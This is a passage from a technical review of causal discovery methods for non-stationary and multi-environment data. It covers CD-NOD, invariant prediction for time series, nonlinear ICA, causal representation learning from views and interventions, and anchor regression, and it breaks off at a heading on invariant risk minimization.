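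Changes in the effects can also identify the graph when the noise stays fixed. Ni gives an example in which X causes Y with a coefficient b that depends on a measured condition, while the noise variances of X and Y stay at 1. In the reversed graph, the noise variance of X would have to be 1/(b² + 1). If b rises from 1 to 3, this variance falls from 0.5 to 0.1, which contradicts the assumption of constant noise and rules out the reversed graph. If b only changes sign, the variance stays the same and both graphs still fit.

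## What do non-stationary time series add?

The methods so far start from separate datasets, each labeled with its environment. Often there is only one long record, such as a brain scan or 18 years of monthly exchange rates, and it is *non-stationary*, meaning its distribution changes over time. Any stretch of it could serve as an environment, but the boundaries between environments aren't marked, and if a mechanism changes gradually, there are no boundaries.

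Consecutive observations also depend on each other. If each value has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, 200 values estimate the mean only about as precisely as 11 independent ones. A test that ignores this dependence can falsely detect a change of mechanism in ordinary fluctuations.

A shared trend can also act as a hidden confounder. Zhang, Huang and colleagues, in *Causal Discovery from Nonstationary/Heterogeneous Data*, give an example that amounts to a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄ in which a time-varying factor, such as economic policy, affects both X₂ and X₄. The only independence among the four variables is then between X₁ and X₃ given X₂. An algorithm that ignores time therefore adds two false edges, one between X₂ and X₄ and one between X₁ and X₄. The second appears because X₂ is a collider between X₁ and policy, so conditioning on X₂ or X₃ opens the path through policy, while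 conditioning on neither leaves the chain open.

Effects do not precede their causes, so time order settles the direction of a *lagged* effect, one that takes at least one measurement interval. *Granger causality*, a standard tool in economics, relies on this and tests whether past values of one variable help to forecast another. Direction is harder to determine for *instantaneous* effects, which happen within a single interval. In monthly data, these include every effect that takes less than a month.

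### Time as the environment variable

CD-NOD uses the time index as the environment variable instead of looking for boundaries between environments. If there are several datasets, it uses the dataset number. Zhang and colleagues introduced the method in 2017, and *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* extended it. The method has three phases.

The first phase finds the adjacencies and the changing mechanisms. CD-NOD starts with an edge between every pair of nodes, including time. It removes the edge between a variable and time if the two are independent given some set of other variables. It removes the edge between two variables if they are independent given some set that may include time. In the example, conditioning on time removes both false edges because policy is assumed to have a fixed value at any given moment. This assumption is called pseudo-causal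 sufficiency.

A time series has only one observation per moment, so conditioning on time in practice means comparing observations from nearby moments. This works only if hidden trends are smooth. The independence test must also be flexible, because a variable that rises and then falls can depend strongly on time without being correlated with it. CD-NOD uses a kernel-based test, whose computing time grows with the cube of the sample size.

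The second phase orients the edges. If only one of two adjacent variables has a changing mechanism, independence tests give the direction, as with any environment variable. If both mechanisms change, CD-NOD checks which factorisation has parts that change independently. It measures how similar P(X) is at every pair of time points and stores the results in a matrix, M₁. It does the same for P(Y | X), which gives M₂, and calculates

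Δ(X → Y) = tr(M₁ H M₂ H) / [tr(M₁ H) · tr(M₂ H)]

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and multiplying by H centres the values. Δ is large if P(X) tends to be similar at the same pairs of times as P(Y | X). CD-NOD calculates the same measure for Y → X and picks the direction with the smaller value. If both values exceed a threshold, it infers a shared hidden trend and leaves the edge undirected.

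Zhang and colleagues called this rule a heuristic. The later paper proved that CD-NOD can identify the direction when both mechanisms change independently, provided the parts of the wrong factorisation always change together. The proof does not cover hidden confounders that vary from one observation to the next, even if their distribution is constant. With such a confounder, P(Y | X) depends partly on the confounder's distribution given X, which changes whenever the mechanism of X changes. The parts of both factorisations then change together, so the direction cannot be identified if both mechanisms change.

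The 2017 version assumed independent observations and covered only instantaneous effects. The extended version handles lagged effects by treating earlier values as additional variables, so five variables with lags of up to two intervals give 15 nodes. It allows no arrows backwards in time, and it conditions on lagged common causes when testing for instantaneous effects.

The third phase estimates how each changing mechanism varies over time. It applies kernel principal component analysis to the mechanism's similarity matrix, which yields one or a few curves that account for most of the differences. A step in a curve indicates a sudden switch, and a slope indicates a gradual drift.

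### How well CD-NOD works

*Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* reports simulations with six variables, four to six of which had mechanisms that drifted over time. With 600 to 1,500 observations, CD-NOD found 90 to 96 per cent of the mechanisms that changed, and 97 to 99 per cent of the mechanisms it marked as changing did change. About five in six mechanisms changed, so marking all of them would have been right about 83 per cent of the time.

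CD-NOD also recovered the graph more accurately than its competitors. The PC algorithm without the time index added many false edges. The methods of Ghassami and colleagues did too, but they assume linear relations, and many of the simulated relations were nonlinear. A version of CD-NOD that estimated the mechanisms separately in windows of 100 observations was the second most accurate. None of the simulated variables depended on earlier values, so these results do not test the extension to lagged effects.

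One application used brain scans from an experiment in which a person either rested or judged whether a sentence matched a picture. The scanner recorded activity every half-second, and the analysis covered 25 brain regions. CD-NOD found changing mechanisms in ten of them and left out 16 edges that PC had found without the time index. The experiment's timetable offers a partial check, because CD-NOD did not use it. For four key regions, the correlations between the estimated curve and the timetable were 0.22, 0.41, 0.47 and 0.49. The method therefore picked up some of the switching between rest and task, but this comparison does not test the arrows between regions.

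In data on ten Hong Kong stocks from 2006 to 2010, the curves shifted around the time of the financial crisis. The arrows are again harder to judge. One runs from Hang Seng Bank to HSBC, which partly owns it, and the paper cites the ownership as support, but an arrow from HSBC to Hang Seng Bank would have seemed just as plausible.

### Invariant prediction without known environments

A researcher who only wants the causes of one variable can adapt invariant causal prediction (ICP) to a single time series. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017) show how in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*. They assume that the response variable, Y, follows the same linear equation throughout, with Gaussian noise of constant variance, but they let the predictors change at any time and in any way.

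Estimating the break points first and then running ICP on the segments can invalidate ICP's guarantee or miss informative changes. Pfister and colleagues instead lay a grid of possible break points over the series. For each set of predictors S, they fit one regression to the whole series and reject S if the residuals differ too much between blocks of the grid.

To decide how much is too much, they divide the residuals by their overall length. If S is invariant, the unknown coefficients and noise variance then cancel:

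(I − P)Y / ‖(I − P)Y‖ = (I − P)ε / ‖(I − P)ε‖

Here P is the matrix that turns Y into its fitted values, I is the identity matrix and ε is the noise. The right-hand side contains only known predictors and Gaussian noise, so we can simulate it many times and count how often chance alone produces differences as large as the observed ones. ICP's limit on false causes therefore holds for any grid, and a poorly placed grid only makes wrong sets harder to reject.

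Looking at the residuals over time does not always reveal a change in slope. Suppose the slope of Y on X is 1 for the first 100 observations and −1 for the next 100. The pooled regression has a slope of about zero, and its residuals have the same mean and variance in both halves. The change shows up only if we regress the residuals on X separately in each half. For gradual changes, Pfister and colleagues offer a test that fits a smooth curve to the residuals over time instead of dividing the data into blocks.

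They handle dependence between observations by including past values of all the variables in every regression, so they search only for instantaneous causes. The dependence even helped in one simulated system, where a shock to a predictor at a single time point spread into later observations and could be enough to identify the predictor as a cause. In other simulations, which had two break points and 100 to 500 observations, using a grid of ten points worked almost as well as knowing the true break points.

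Pfister and colleagues also looked for causes of monthly changes in the exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc from 1999 to 2017. With four lags, three of their five tests identified two of the nine predictors at the 5 per cent level: Swiss GDP and the share of foreign currency investments in the Swiss National Bank's assets. The share of foreign currency investments is a plausible cause, because the bank buys foreign currency to weaken the franc. Swiss GDP is doubtful, because the series is in euros and is calculated using the monthly exchange rate, so the response variable partly determines this predictor.

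### Regimes that come back

Some systems switch between a few states, as the weather does with the seasons. A *regime* consists of all the periods in which the mechanisms are the same, even if those periods are not consecutive. If we recognise that a regime has returned, we can use more data to estimate its mechanisms.

Several methods for non-stationary time series belong to the PCMCI family, which uses independence tests to find causal graphs. PCMCI+, the basic version for instantaneous and lagged effects, assumes stationarity. *SpaceTime* (Mameche, Cornanguer et al., 2025) compares other members of the family with CD-NOD and with its own method, also called SpaceTime.

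| Method | Changes it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CD-NOD | smooth changes over time | recurring regimes |
| Regime-PCMCI | recurring regimes, each stationary | differences between several series |
| PCMCI-Ω | effects that repeat periodically | irregular changes |
| J-PCMCI+ | differences between series and over time | finding the regimes, or grouping similar series |
| SpaceTime | recurring regimes and differences between series | regimes that switch at different times in different series |

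SpaceTime looks for the explanation that takes the fewest bits to write down, counting both the mechanisms and the data given the mechanisms. If two winters or two rivers share a mechanism, describing it once takes fewer bits than describing it twice. But merging periods with different mechanisms worsens the fit, so the data take more bits. The algorithm starts with an empty graph and repeats three steps until nothing changes: it looks for break points, groups the periods and series that seem to share mechanisms, and adds or removes arrows. It models the mechanisms with Gaussian processes, a flexible family of curves.

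Mameche and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the true graph, break points and groups have the shortest description. The theorem requires faithfulness, mechanisms that change independently, and regimes that last long enough to estimate each mechanism. The arrows must be the same in every series and at all times, and all the series must switch regimes together. This last assumption is reasonable for seasons in neighbouring river basins, but not if someone builds a dam on one of the rivers. The theorem also assumes there are no hidden confounders, not even the shared trends that CD-NOD allows. The result applies to the model with the best possible score, which a step-by-step search may not find.

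### Recovering hidden sources from a nonlinear mixture

Changes over time can also reveal unmeasured variables. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) tries to recover independent hidden signals, called sources, from observed mixtures. For example, each sensor on a person's head picks up a mixture of signals from different parts of the brain. ICA can separate the sources if the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, but a single unchanging distribution does not identify them if the mixing can be any smooth function.

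Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, showed that non-stationarity can solve this problem. Their method, *time-contrastive learning*, cuts the series into segments and trains a neural network to predict each observation's segment. To do this well, the network has to learn how the distribution differs between segments. If the mixing stays the same, these differences can come only from the sources. After training, the researcher discards the classifier and keeps the features in the network's last hidden layer.

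Suppose there are n sources, s₁ to sₙ, and as many observed variables, x. The theorem assumes that the log density of x in segment τ has the form

log p_τ(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ(τ) q(sᵢ) + log |det J(x)| − log Z(τ)

The parameter λᵢ(τ) sets the shape of source i's distribution in segment τ. For Gaussian sources with mean zero, λᵢ(τ) is the inverse variance and q(s) is −s²/2. J contains the derivatives of the sources with respect to x, and Z normalizes the distribution.

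With unlimited data, an ideal classifier learns the difference between log p_τ(x) and log p₁(x). The J term cancels, as it did in Montagna's proof, and apart from a constant this leaves

Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(sᵢ).

Each segment after the first thus supplies one weighted sum of the q(sᵢ). If n of these sums have linearly independent weights, the network's n features are a linear mixture of the q(sᵢ), which linear ICA can then separate. Since the first segment is the reference, n sources require at least n + 1 segments, or 21 for 20 sources.

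There must be enough segments, and their weight vectors must be linearly independent. In the two-variable example from the previous section, the noise variances were (1, 1), (2, 4) and (4, 2), which give linearly independent weights (−0.5, −0.75) and (−0.75, −0.5). If both variances had doubled and then quadrupled, the weights would have been (−0.5, −0.5) and (−0.75, −0.75). Both sums would then depend on the sources only through q(s₁) + q(s₂), and no classifier could separate the two sources.

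The method recovers q(sᵢ), typically something like the square or absolute value of the source, not the source itself. For Gaussian sources and some others, the signs are also identifiable in theory, but Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that recovering them in practice may be very difficult.

In simulations with 20 sources, the method recovered the q(sᵢ) reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while the alternatives failed. It did better with more segments and worse with more complicated mixing. The researchers also trained it on brain recordings from nine resting volunteers, then used the features to classify which kind of stimulus, if any, the same people were receiving in other sessions. These features worked better than those from the other methods, which shows that they are useful but not that they are the true sources.

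### From hidden sources to causal direction

In a structural causal model, the noise terms play the part of the sources and the equations do the mixing. Monti, Zhang and Hyvärinen (2019), in *Causal Discovery with General Non-Linear Relationships Using Non-Linear ICA*, use this to find the direction between two variables. If X₁ causes X₂, then

X₁ = f₁(N₁),  X₂ = f₂(X₁, N₂).

Time-contrastive learning can recover the two noise terms, but it doesn't identify which variable each belongs to. Monti and colleagues therefore test each observed variable for independence from each recovered noise term. If X₁ causes X₂, then X₁ depends only on N₁, while X₂ depends on both N₁ and N₂, so the only independent pair is X₁ and N₂. If exactly one of the four tests finds no dependence, the observed variable in that test is the cause.

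They prove that with unlimited data this method gives the right answer with probability 1 − α, where α is the error rate of the tests. The proof requires at least three environments (n + 1, for n = 2 noise terms), smooth functions, no hidden confounders, and noise that meets the assumptions of time-contrastive learning.

With few environments, the linear ICA step can fail. If both noise terms happen to be strong in the same environments, their squares are correlated in the pooled data, and ordinary linear ICA assumes that they are independent. Monti and colleagues replace it with a version that models each environment separately. For researchers who already know that one variable causes the other, they also offer a measure that always gives a direction:

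R = I(X₂, N₁) − I(X₁, N₂)

Here, I is mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent, and N₁ and N₂ are the noise terms matched to X₁ and X₂. A positive R means that X₁ is the cause, and a negative R means that X₂ is the cause.

In simulations with 512 observations per environment, Monti and colleagues' method identified the correct cause more often than competing methods, including CD-NOD, although every method became less accurate as the relations became more strongly nonlinear. The data were simulated from the model their method assumes, which favoured it. The number of independence tests grows with the square of the number of variables, so for larger systems they first run PC and use their own method only for the edges PC leaves undirected. They tried this on scans of six brain regions in one person on 84 days, treating each day as an environment. The true graph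 is unknown, so they could only check which of the inferred arrows were consistent with known anatomy.

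## Can multiple views or environments identify causal variables that are not observed directly?

The methods so far assume that each column of the data is a variable with its own causes and effects. But a camera records pixels. If one ball in a picture pushes another, the causal variables are the balls' positions, and each position affects many pixels. Similarly, the activity of thousands of genes may reflect a much smaller number of hidden processes in the cell. *Causal representation learning* is the attempt to recover the hidden causal variables and their graph from such data.

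Most of the theory models the observed data as X = g(Z), where the hidden variables Z₁, …, Z_d follow a structural causal model and g is an unknown *mixing* function. This function is the same in every environment, and each observation corresponds to exactly one set of hidden values.

The order and scale of the hidden variables always remain ambiguous, because nobody has observed them directly. For example, a model that uses the logarithm of a ball's height produces the same pictures as one that uses the height itself, if its mixing function first undoes the logarithm. The hidden variables are *identifiable up to reordering and rescaling* if any two models that fit the data differ only in these ways. Rescaling can mean applying any smooth, invertible function to each variable separately. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve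 and colleagues, 2023) proves that data from interventions can never remove these ambiguities, but that a suitable measure of each arrow's strength is the same in all the equivalent models. Researchers can therefore compare the strength of an effect between experiments, but can't predict the result of an intervention in physical units.

Far less can be identified from a single environment. The structural equations turn independent noise terms into Z, and g turns Z into X. A model that combines both steps into one mixing function and treats the noise terms as the hidden variables fits the data equally well, but has no causal arrows. Even the noise terms are not identifiable, because a single distribution is not enough to recover the sources of a nonlinear mixture.

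### Matched views of the same state

Measuring the same state more than once can provide more information. Each measurement is called a *view*, so an image and its caption are two views. In *Multi-View Causal Discovery without Non-Gaussianity*, Heurtebise, Chehab and colleagues (2025) compare views to seeing one object from different angles, and environments to seeing different objects. Each data point in one view is paired with a data point in the other. Environments are separate samples, so researchers can compare only their distributions.

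Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, imagine a Rosetta Stone with only two texts, both in unknown languages. In the simplest version of their model, two views mix the same independent sources with different nonlinear functions, and noise disturbs each source separately before it enters the second view. They train a classifier to distinguish matched pairs of observations from mismatched ones. An ideal classifier learns

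log p(x₁, x₂) − log [p(x₁) p(x₂)] = Σᵢ hᵢ(sᵢ, s̃ᵢ)

where s̃ᵢ is the noisy version of source sᵢ. The terms that describe how the mixing functions stretch space cancel, as they do in time-contrastive learning. What remains is a sum with one term per source, so a classifier restricted to sums of this form has to separate the sources.

The method identifies the sources up to reordering and rescaling if the views are sufficiently distinct. Roughly, this means that the distribution of each noisy source must vary in enough ways with the value of the original. The noise is essential because without it each view would be a function of the other, and any other set of independent sources that fitted one view would also fit the other. If both views are noisy, the method recovers noisy versions of the sources, which approach the true ones as the noise shrinks.

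Independent sources cannot cause one another, so this result does not cover causal variables. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, allow the hidden variables to affect each other, but identify only a block of them. They study a common way of training image models, which crops or recolours a picture and trains a network to represent both versions similarly. The *content* consists of the hidden variables that these alterations leave unchanged, and the *style* consists of those that can change. Content may cause style, but not the reverse. The encoder h, which turns a picture x into its representation, minimises

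E‖h(x) − h(x̃)‖² − H(h(x))

where x̃ is the altered picture and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the representations are. An encoder that used a style variable would give different outputs whenever that variable changed, so the best encoder ignores style. The entropy term stops the encoder from giving every picture the same representation, and rewards it for keeping all the content.

With unlimited data, the representation contains everything about the content and nothing else, although it may blend the individual content variables. The theorem requires that the researcher knows the number of content variables and that every style variable sometimes changes.

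Tests on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object show how hard it is to choose suitable alterations. Changing only the hues in the rendering program produced a representation that predicted the kind of object perfectly. With ordinary colour distortion of the finished picture, accuracy fell to 0.42. With small crops alone it was 0.14, about chance level, apparently because the encoder could match the two versions by their background colour. Combining small crops with colour distortion restored accuracy to 1.00.

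### Views that overlap only partly

A patient's X-ray, MRI scan and blood test each show a different part of their health. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument about content to any number of such views. An encoder for the X-ray and an encoder for the blood test can produce matching outputs for every patient only if both use information that the two tests share. Training the encoders to match while keeping their outputs spread out therefore recovers the shared block. Yao and colleagues prove that one encoder per view is enough to recover the shared blocks of all combinations of views.

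One example has six hidden variables and four views. View 1 omits variable 6, view 2 omits 4, view 3 omits 5 and view 4 omits 3. The first three views share variables 1, 2 and 3, while all four share only 1 and 2. If variable 3 is independent of 1 and 2, we can isolate it by removing the block shared by all four views from the block shared by the first three. If it depends on them, we cannot generally do this. Variables 1 and 2 stay mixed together because every view contains both.

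More views can separate more variables, but only if the views overlap in different ways. Even if every block contains only one variable, the causal arrows between the variables remain unknown. To find them, Yao and colleagues suggest running a standard causal discovery algorithm that assumes a particular form for the equations, such as nonlinear effects with additive noise.

### Using views to orient arrows between observed variables

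Multiple views can also help identify the direction of causation when researchers observe the causal variables directly. Heurtebise and colleagues study linear systems in which all the noise may be Gaussian, so one view would not identify the causal graph. The views share a causal order, but their coefficients may differ. No view has hidden confounders within it, but each variable's noise is correlated between views, for example because several people's brains respond to the same stimulus.

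Suppose X causes Y with coefficient 1 in two views, and all noise variances are 1. The noise of X has a correlation of 0.8 between the views, and the noise of Y has a correlation of 0.2. If we regress Y on X in each view, the residual is the noise of Y, which is uncorrelated with X in both views. If we regress X on Y instead, the slope is 0.5 and the residual is half of X minus half of the noise of Y. Regression always makes this residual uncorrelated with Y in its own view, but its covariance with Y in the other view is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, which rules out the reversed graph.

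If both noise correlations were 0.5, this covariance would be zero and the direction would stay unknown. The theorem therefore requires that, for every arrow, the cause's noise and the effect's noise have correlations of different sizes between some pair of views. The two variables must also be correlated in at least one of those views. Under these conditions, the data identify all the coefficients and show which variables are ancestors of which. Two views can be enough, and nothing has to change between them.

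Heurtebise and colleagues applied the method to magnetic recordings of brain activity from 98 people who pressed a button in response to sights and sounds, treating each person as a view. Recordings of resting people would not have been suitable, because one person's brain activity is unrelated to another's without a common stimulus. Many of the strongest estimated effects linked matching regions in the two hemispheres. In 50 repetitions with 30 randomly chosen people each, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.67.

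The links between hemispheres fit earlier findings, but those findings were about correlations, so they don't confirm the arrows' directions. Brain scans of nine people judging rhymes provide a small check on direction. The method found an arrow from the task to a visual region on the left side of the brain, and the reverse was impossible because the experimenters set the task's timing.

### One intervention on each hidden variable

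If the data are unpaired, researchers can compare environments in which interventions changed different hidden variables. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) prove that, when the structural equations and the mixing function are linear, observational data and one hard intervention on each hidden variable identify the variables, the graph and the intervention targets, up to reordering and rescaling. If one hidden variable has no intervention, identification can fail. When d causal variables are observed directly, d − 1 single-variable interventions are enough to identify the graph, so hiding the variables adds one intervention in the worst case.

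An example from Squires and colleagues shows why every variable may need an intervention. In it, U₁ and U₂ are independent noise terms with variance 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variables | Z₁ = −Z₂ + U₁, Z₂ = U₂ | Z₁ = U₁, Z₂ = U₂ |
| First observed variable | X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ | X₁ = −2Z₁ + 4Z₂ |
| Second observed variable | X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂ | X₂ = 2Z₁ − 3Z₂ |

In model A, Z₂ causes Z₁, while in model B neither causes the other. In both models, X₁ = −2U₁ + 4U₂ and X₂ = 2U₁ − 3U₂, so both produce the same distribution of observational data, and the same distribution under any intervention that changes only the variance of Z₂.

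A hard intervention on Z₁ distinguishes model A from model B. If model A is true and the intervention leaves the variance of U₁ at 1, the variance of X₁ falls from 20 to 8. In model B, an intervention on Z₁ cannot bring this variance below 16. An intervention on Z₂ could bring it to 8, but the covariance of X₁ and X₂ would then be −7, compared with −6 in model A.

Changing only the variance of U₁ would not have helped, because the two models would still have produced the same data distributions. Changes in noise alone can identify the graph when the variables are observed, but here an unknown mixing function can account for the arrows' effects. Soft interventions that change how a hidden variable depends on its parents are more useful. One such intervention on each hidden variable identifies which variables are ancestors of which, but not the exact arrows. Yang and colleagues' result that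 soft interventions identify as much as hard ones when observational data are available therefore doesn't extend to hidden variables.

*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) extends the result for hard interventions to systems with more hidden variables than observed ones, using higher-order statistics as well as variances and covariances.

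### Nonlinear mixing

An image is not a linear function of the positions of the objects in it. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) allows the mixing function to be a polynomial and uses interventions that hold one hidden variable at a fixed value.

The first step limits how the recovered variables can differ from the true ones. Suppose there is one hidden variable, z, and the true and learned mixing functions both have degree two. The recovered variable cannot contain z², because the learned function would square it and produce a z⁴ term, which the true function cannot produce. The same reasoning with several hidden variables shows that each recovered variable is a weighted sum of the true ones, plus a constant.

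The second step requires one recovered variable, which is a weighted sum of the hidden variables, to stay constant throughout the interventional data. The intervention fixes its target while the other hidden variables vary, so giving any of those a non-zero weight would make the sum vary. The recovered variable therefore depends only on the target. This holds for any causal graph, even one with cycles. For other smooth mixing functions, Ahuja and colleagues need several interventions on each variable, at different fixed values, and recover the variables only approximately.

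*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) allows any smooth mixing function but assumes linear equations with Gaussian noise for the hidden variables Z. The difference in log density between an intervention and the observational data is then a quadratic function of Z, because the stretching term of the mixing function cancels. This restricts the remaining ambiguity to linear functions, so the argument for linear mixing then applies.

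### Two interventions on each hidden variable

With two hard interventions on each variable, neither the causal model nor the mixing function has to take a particular form. Suppose that Z₁ causes Z₂, and that two interventions give Z₂ a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, one with mean 0 and the other with mean 1. The mechanism of Z₁ is the same in both environments. For any picture x, the difference in log density between them is

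log p′(x) − log p(x) = z₂ − 0.5.

The terms for Z₁ and for the mixing function cancel, so the comparison gives the hidden value of Z₂. If we compared one intervention with the observational data instead, the difference would also depend on Z₁ through the original mechanism P(z₂ | z₁).

von Kügelgen and colleagues used this argument in 2023 to prove that two different hard interventions on each hidden variable identify the variables and the graph. The researcher has to know which two environments share a target, but not what the target is. The theorem assumes faithfulness and a known number of hidden variables, and it needs no observational data. If there are only two hidden variables, observational data and one hard intervention on each are enough, unless the original and new mechanisms happen to match in a special way.

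*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) uses the score, the gradient of the log density. If two environments have hard interventions on the same hidden variable, their scores differ only in the entry for that variable. In the example, the difference is 0 for Z₁ and 1 for Z₂. The algorithm therefore looks for an encoder that makes as many entries of these differences zero as possible. It calculates the differences from the observed data and uses the derivatives of the learned mixing function to convert them into differences for the hidden variables. If observational data are also available, the method identifies the variables and graph even if the researcher does not know which environments share a target, and it does not require faithfulness.

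The table lists results for d hidden variables. All results hold up to reordering and rescaling of these variables. The environments include the observational one unless otherwise noted.

| Source | Hidden causal model | Mixing | Interventions on each variable | Environments | What the data identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | linear | linear | one hard | d + 1 | variables and graph |
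| Squires and colleagues | linear | linear | one soft | d + 1 | ancestors |
| Varici and colleagues | any | linear | one hard | d + 1 | variables and graph |
| Varici and colleagues | sufficiently nonlinear | linear | one soft | d + 1 | graph; some variables blended with parents |
| Ahuja and colleagues | any | polynomial | one that fixes its value | d + 1 | variables |
| Buchholz and colleagues | linear Gaussian | any smooth | one hard | d + 1 | variables and graph |
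| Buchholz and colleagues | linear Gaussian | any smooth | one soft | d + 1 | ancestors |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | any | any smooth | two hard, in known pairs | 2d, none observational | variables and graph |
| Varici and colleagues | any | any smooth | two hard, in unknown pairs | 2d + 1 | variables and graph |

All these results need more environments as the number of hidden variables grows, unlike Montagna and Locatello's theorem for observed variables.

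Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, show when at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable is enough to recover the causal graph. They do not assume a particular form for the equations or a known number of hidden variables. According to Varici and colleagues, the result applies to a restricted class of graphs and does not recover the hidden variables themselves.

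### A common principle

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) argues that the methods for views and for interventions share one idea. As Varici and colleagues summarise it, each method aligns the representation with a known symmetry in the data. The researcher knows that something stays the same between certain observations or environments, and looks for a representation in which it does.

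Two views of the same state share a block of hidden variables whose values are the same in both views. When an intervention fixes a hidden variable, that variable's value stays the same throughout the data from that intervention. When two hard interventions have the same target, the scores of all the other hidden variables stay the same between them.

Identifying the hidden variables and identifying the arrows between them require different assumptions. The arguments about shared blocks and fixed values would work even if the hidden variables were correlated for reasons unrelated to the graph. Finding the arrows requires a further assumption, such as faithfulness or a restricted form for the equations.

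### From theorems to images and cells

Most of these theorems assume that each environment changes exactly one hidden variable, but two hospitals or countries will rarely differ so simply. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) allows interventions on several hidden variables at once, but assumes linear mixing and hard interventions. Varici and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Ahuja and others that also handles soft interventions on several variables, and even a hidden graph that differs between data points. This method recovers less, because it only separates the variables that the interventions did not target from the rest.

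Experiments on cells come closer to the theory, because biologists can alter one gene at a time. Squires and colleagues used measurements of 90,000 lung cancer cells with 83 different mutations of KRAS, a gene involved in cancer. Their model assumes that each mutation changes only one hidden process, and they provide a test for some consequences of this assumption. Nobody knows the true hidden processes, so to check the algorithm they fitted a model to ten of the mutations and 100 genes, simulated new data from it, and tried to recover the model from those data. They succeeded, but with sample sizes of 1 million to 100 million, all more than ten times the number of cells in the original dataset.

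von Kügelgen and colleagues tested their 2023 theorem mainly on simulations with two hidden and two observed variables. They fitted a separate model for each possible graph and assignment of intervention targets. The correct model fitted new data best in most of the 50 simulated systems, but not in all. Trying every combination in this way would quickly become impractical with more variables.

Yao and colleagues used images to measure how well their method separated the individual hidden variables, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.42 on one set of images and 0.30 on another, compared with 0.11 and 0.09 for an earlier method. In theory, both methods should have recovered the variables. Yao and colleagues suggest that theirs did better because it does not have to reconstruct the whole image. They say their theory does not cover finite samples or discrete variables, such as the kind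 of object in an image.

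## Do predictors that are stable across environments rely on causes?

Invariant causal prediction uses stable relations to find causes. Machine learning researchers often want predictions that stay accurate in a new hospital or country, and care about causes only if knowing them helps with that.

In the chain X₁ → Y → X₂ from the section on invariant causal prediction, predicting Y with the average of X₁ and X₂ gives a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for its parent X₁ alone. If someone then sets X₂ to 10, Y doesn't change, so the prediction from X₁ still has an error of 1, but the error of the average rises to about 26. More generally, a correct model of Y given all its parents stays correct under any intervention that doesn't change the mechanism of Y.

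A predictor that is stable across environments does not always rely on causes. If the environments differ only in X₁, the predictor that uses X₂ is stable too. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) note in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that only a model based on exactly the target's parents is stable across all possible interventions on the predictor variables. How much a stable predictor reveals about causes therefore depends on how the environments differ.

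### Causes as protection against the worst case

Bühlmann turns this into a definition of causal coefficients as the solution to a prediction problem. Choose the coefficients b that minimise

max over environments e of E[(Yᵉ − b·Xᵉ)²]

where the environments include every change to the predictors, however large, that neither acts directly on Y nor alters its mechanism. If the true coefficients are β and the noise is ε, the prediction error is ε + (β − b)·X. Whenever b differs from β, some environment makes the second term as large as we like. Only b = β keeps the worst case finite.

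This protection is expensive if large changes never happen. *Anchor regression*, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a compromise for changes of limited size. An *anchor*, A, is an observed variable that nothing else in the system affects, such as a label for the environment. The method minimises

E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ E[(P_A R)²], with R = Y − b·X

where P_A R is the part of the residual that the anchor predicts. If A labels the environments, this part is the average residual in each one, so a large γ penalises predictors that are systematically too high in one environment and too low in another. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary regression. As γ grows, the result approaches instrumental variables regression, a standard method in economics for estimating effects despite hidden confounders.

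In a linear system, the objective for a given γ equals the worst-case error over a specific set of new environments. These are the ones that shift the variables in the same directions as the anchor does in the data, with up to γ times the variance. For example, let a hidden confounder H affect both variables:

X = A + H,  Y = X + H

with A and H independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal effect of X on Y is 1, and ordinary regression gives a slope of 1.5. The residual for a slope b is (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H, so the objective is (2 − b)² + γ(1 − b)².

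| Variance of A in the new environment | Best slope | Error of best slope | Error of ordinary regression | Error of causal slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 99 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 25 | 1 |

The causal slope is never the best choice in the table, but its error never grows. Someone who expects moderate shifts does better with a slope between the two.

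Anchor regression also allows the anchor to affect Y directly, in which case a stable slope can differ from the causal effect. If each unit of A also directly raises Y by 0.5, the slope for large γ is 1.5, although the causal effect of X is still 1. The slope of 1.5 is stable because the anchor always moves X and Y in the same proportion. Bühlmann calls variables that are important in this sense "diluted causal".

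In Bühlmann's simulations, anchor regression with γ = 7 had clearly smaller errors than ordinary regression when the anchors varied more in the new data than in the training data. Without that extra variation, it did slightly worse. A version for random forests was less dependable. Under strong shifts, it cut the median error by 29 per cent in one nonlinear system but doubled it in another that had a linear trend, which random forests extrapolate badly. When a straight line was fitted before the forest, adding the anchor penalty cut the median error in the second system by 83 per cent.

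### Invariant risk minimization

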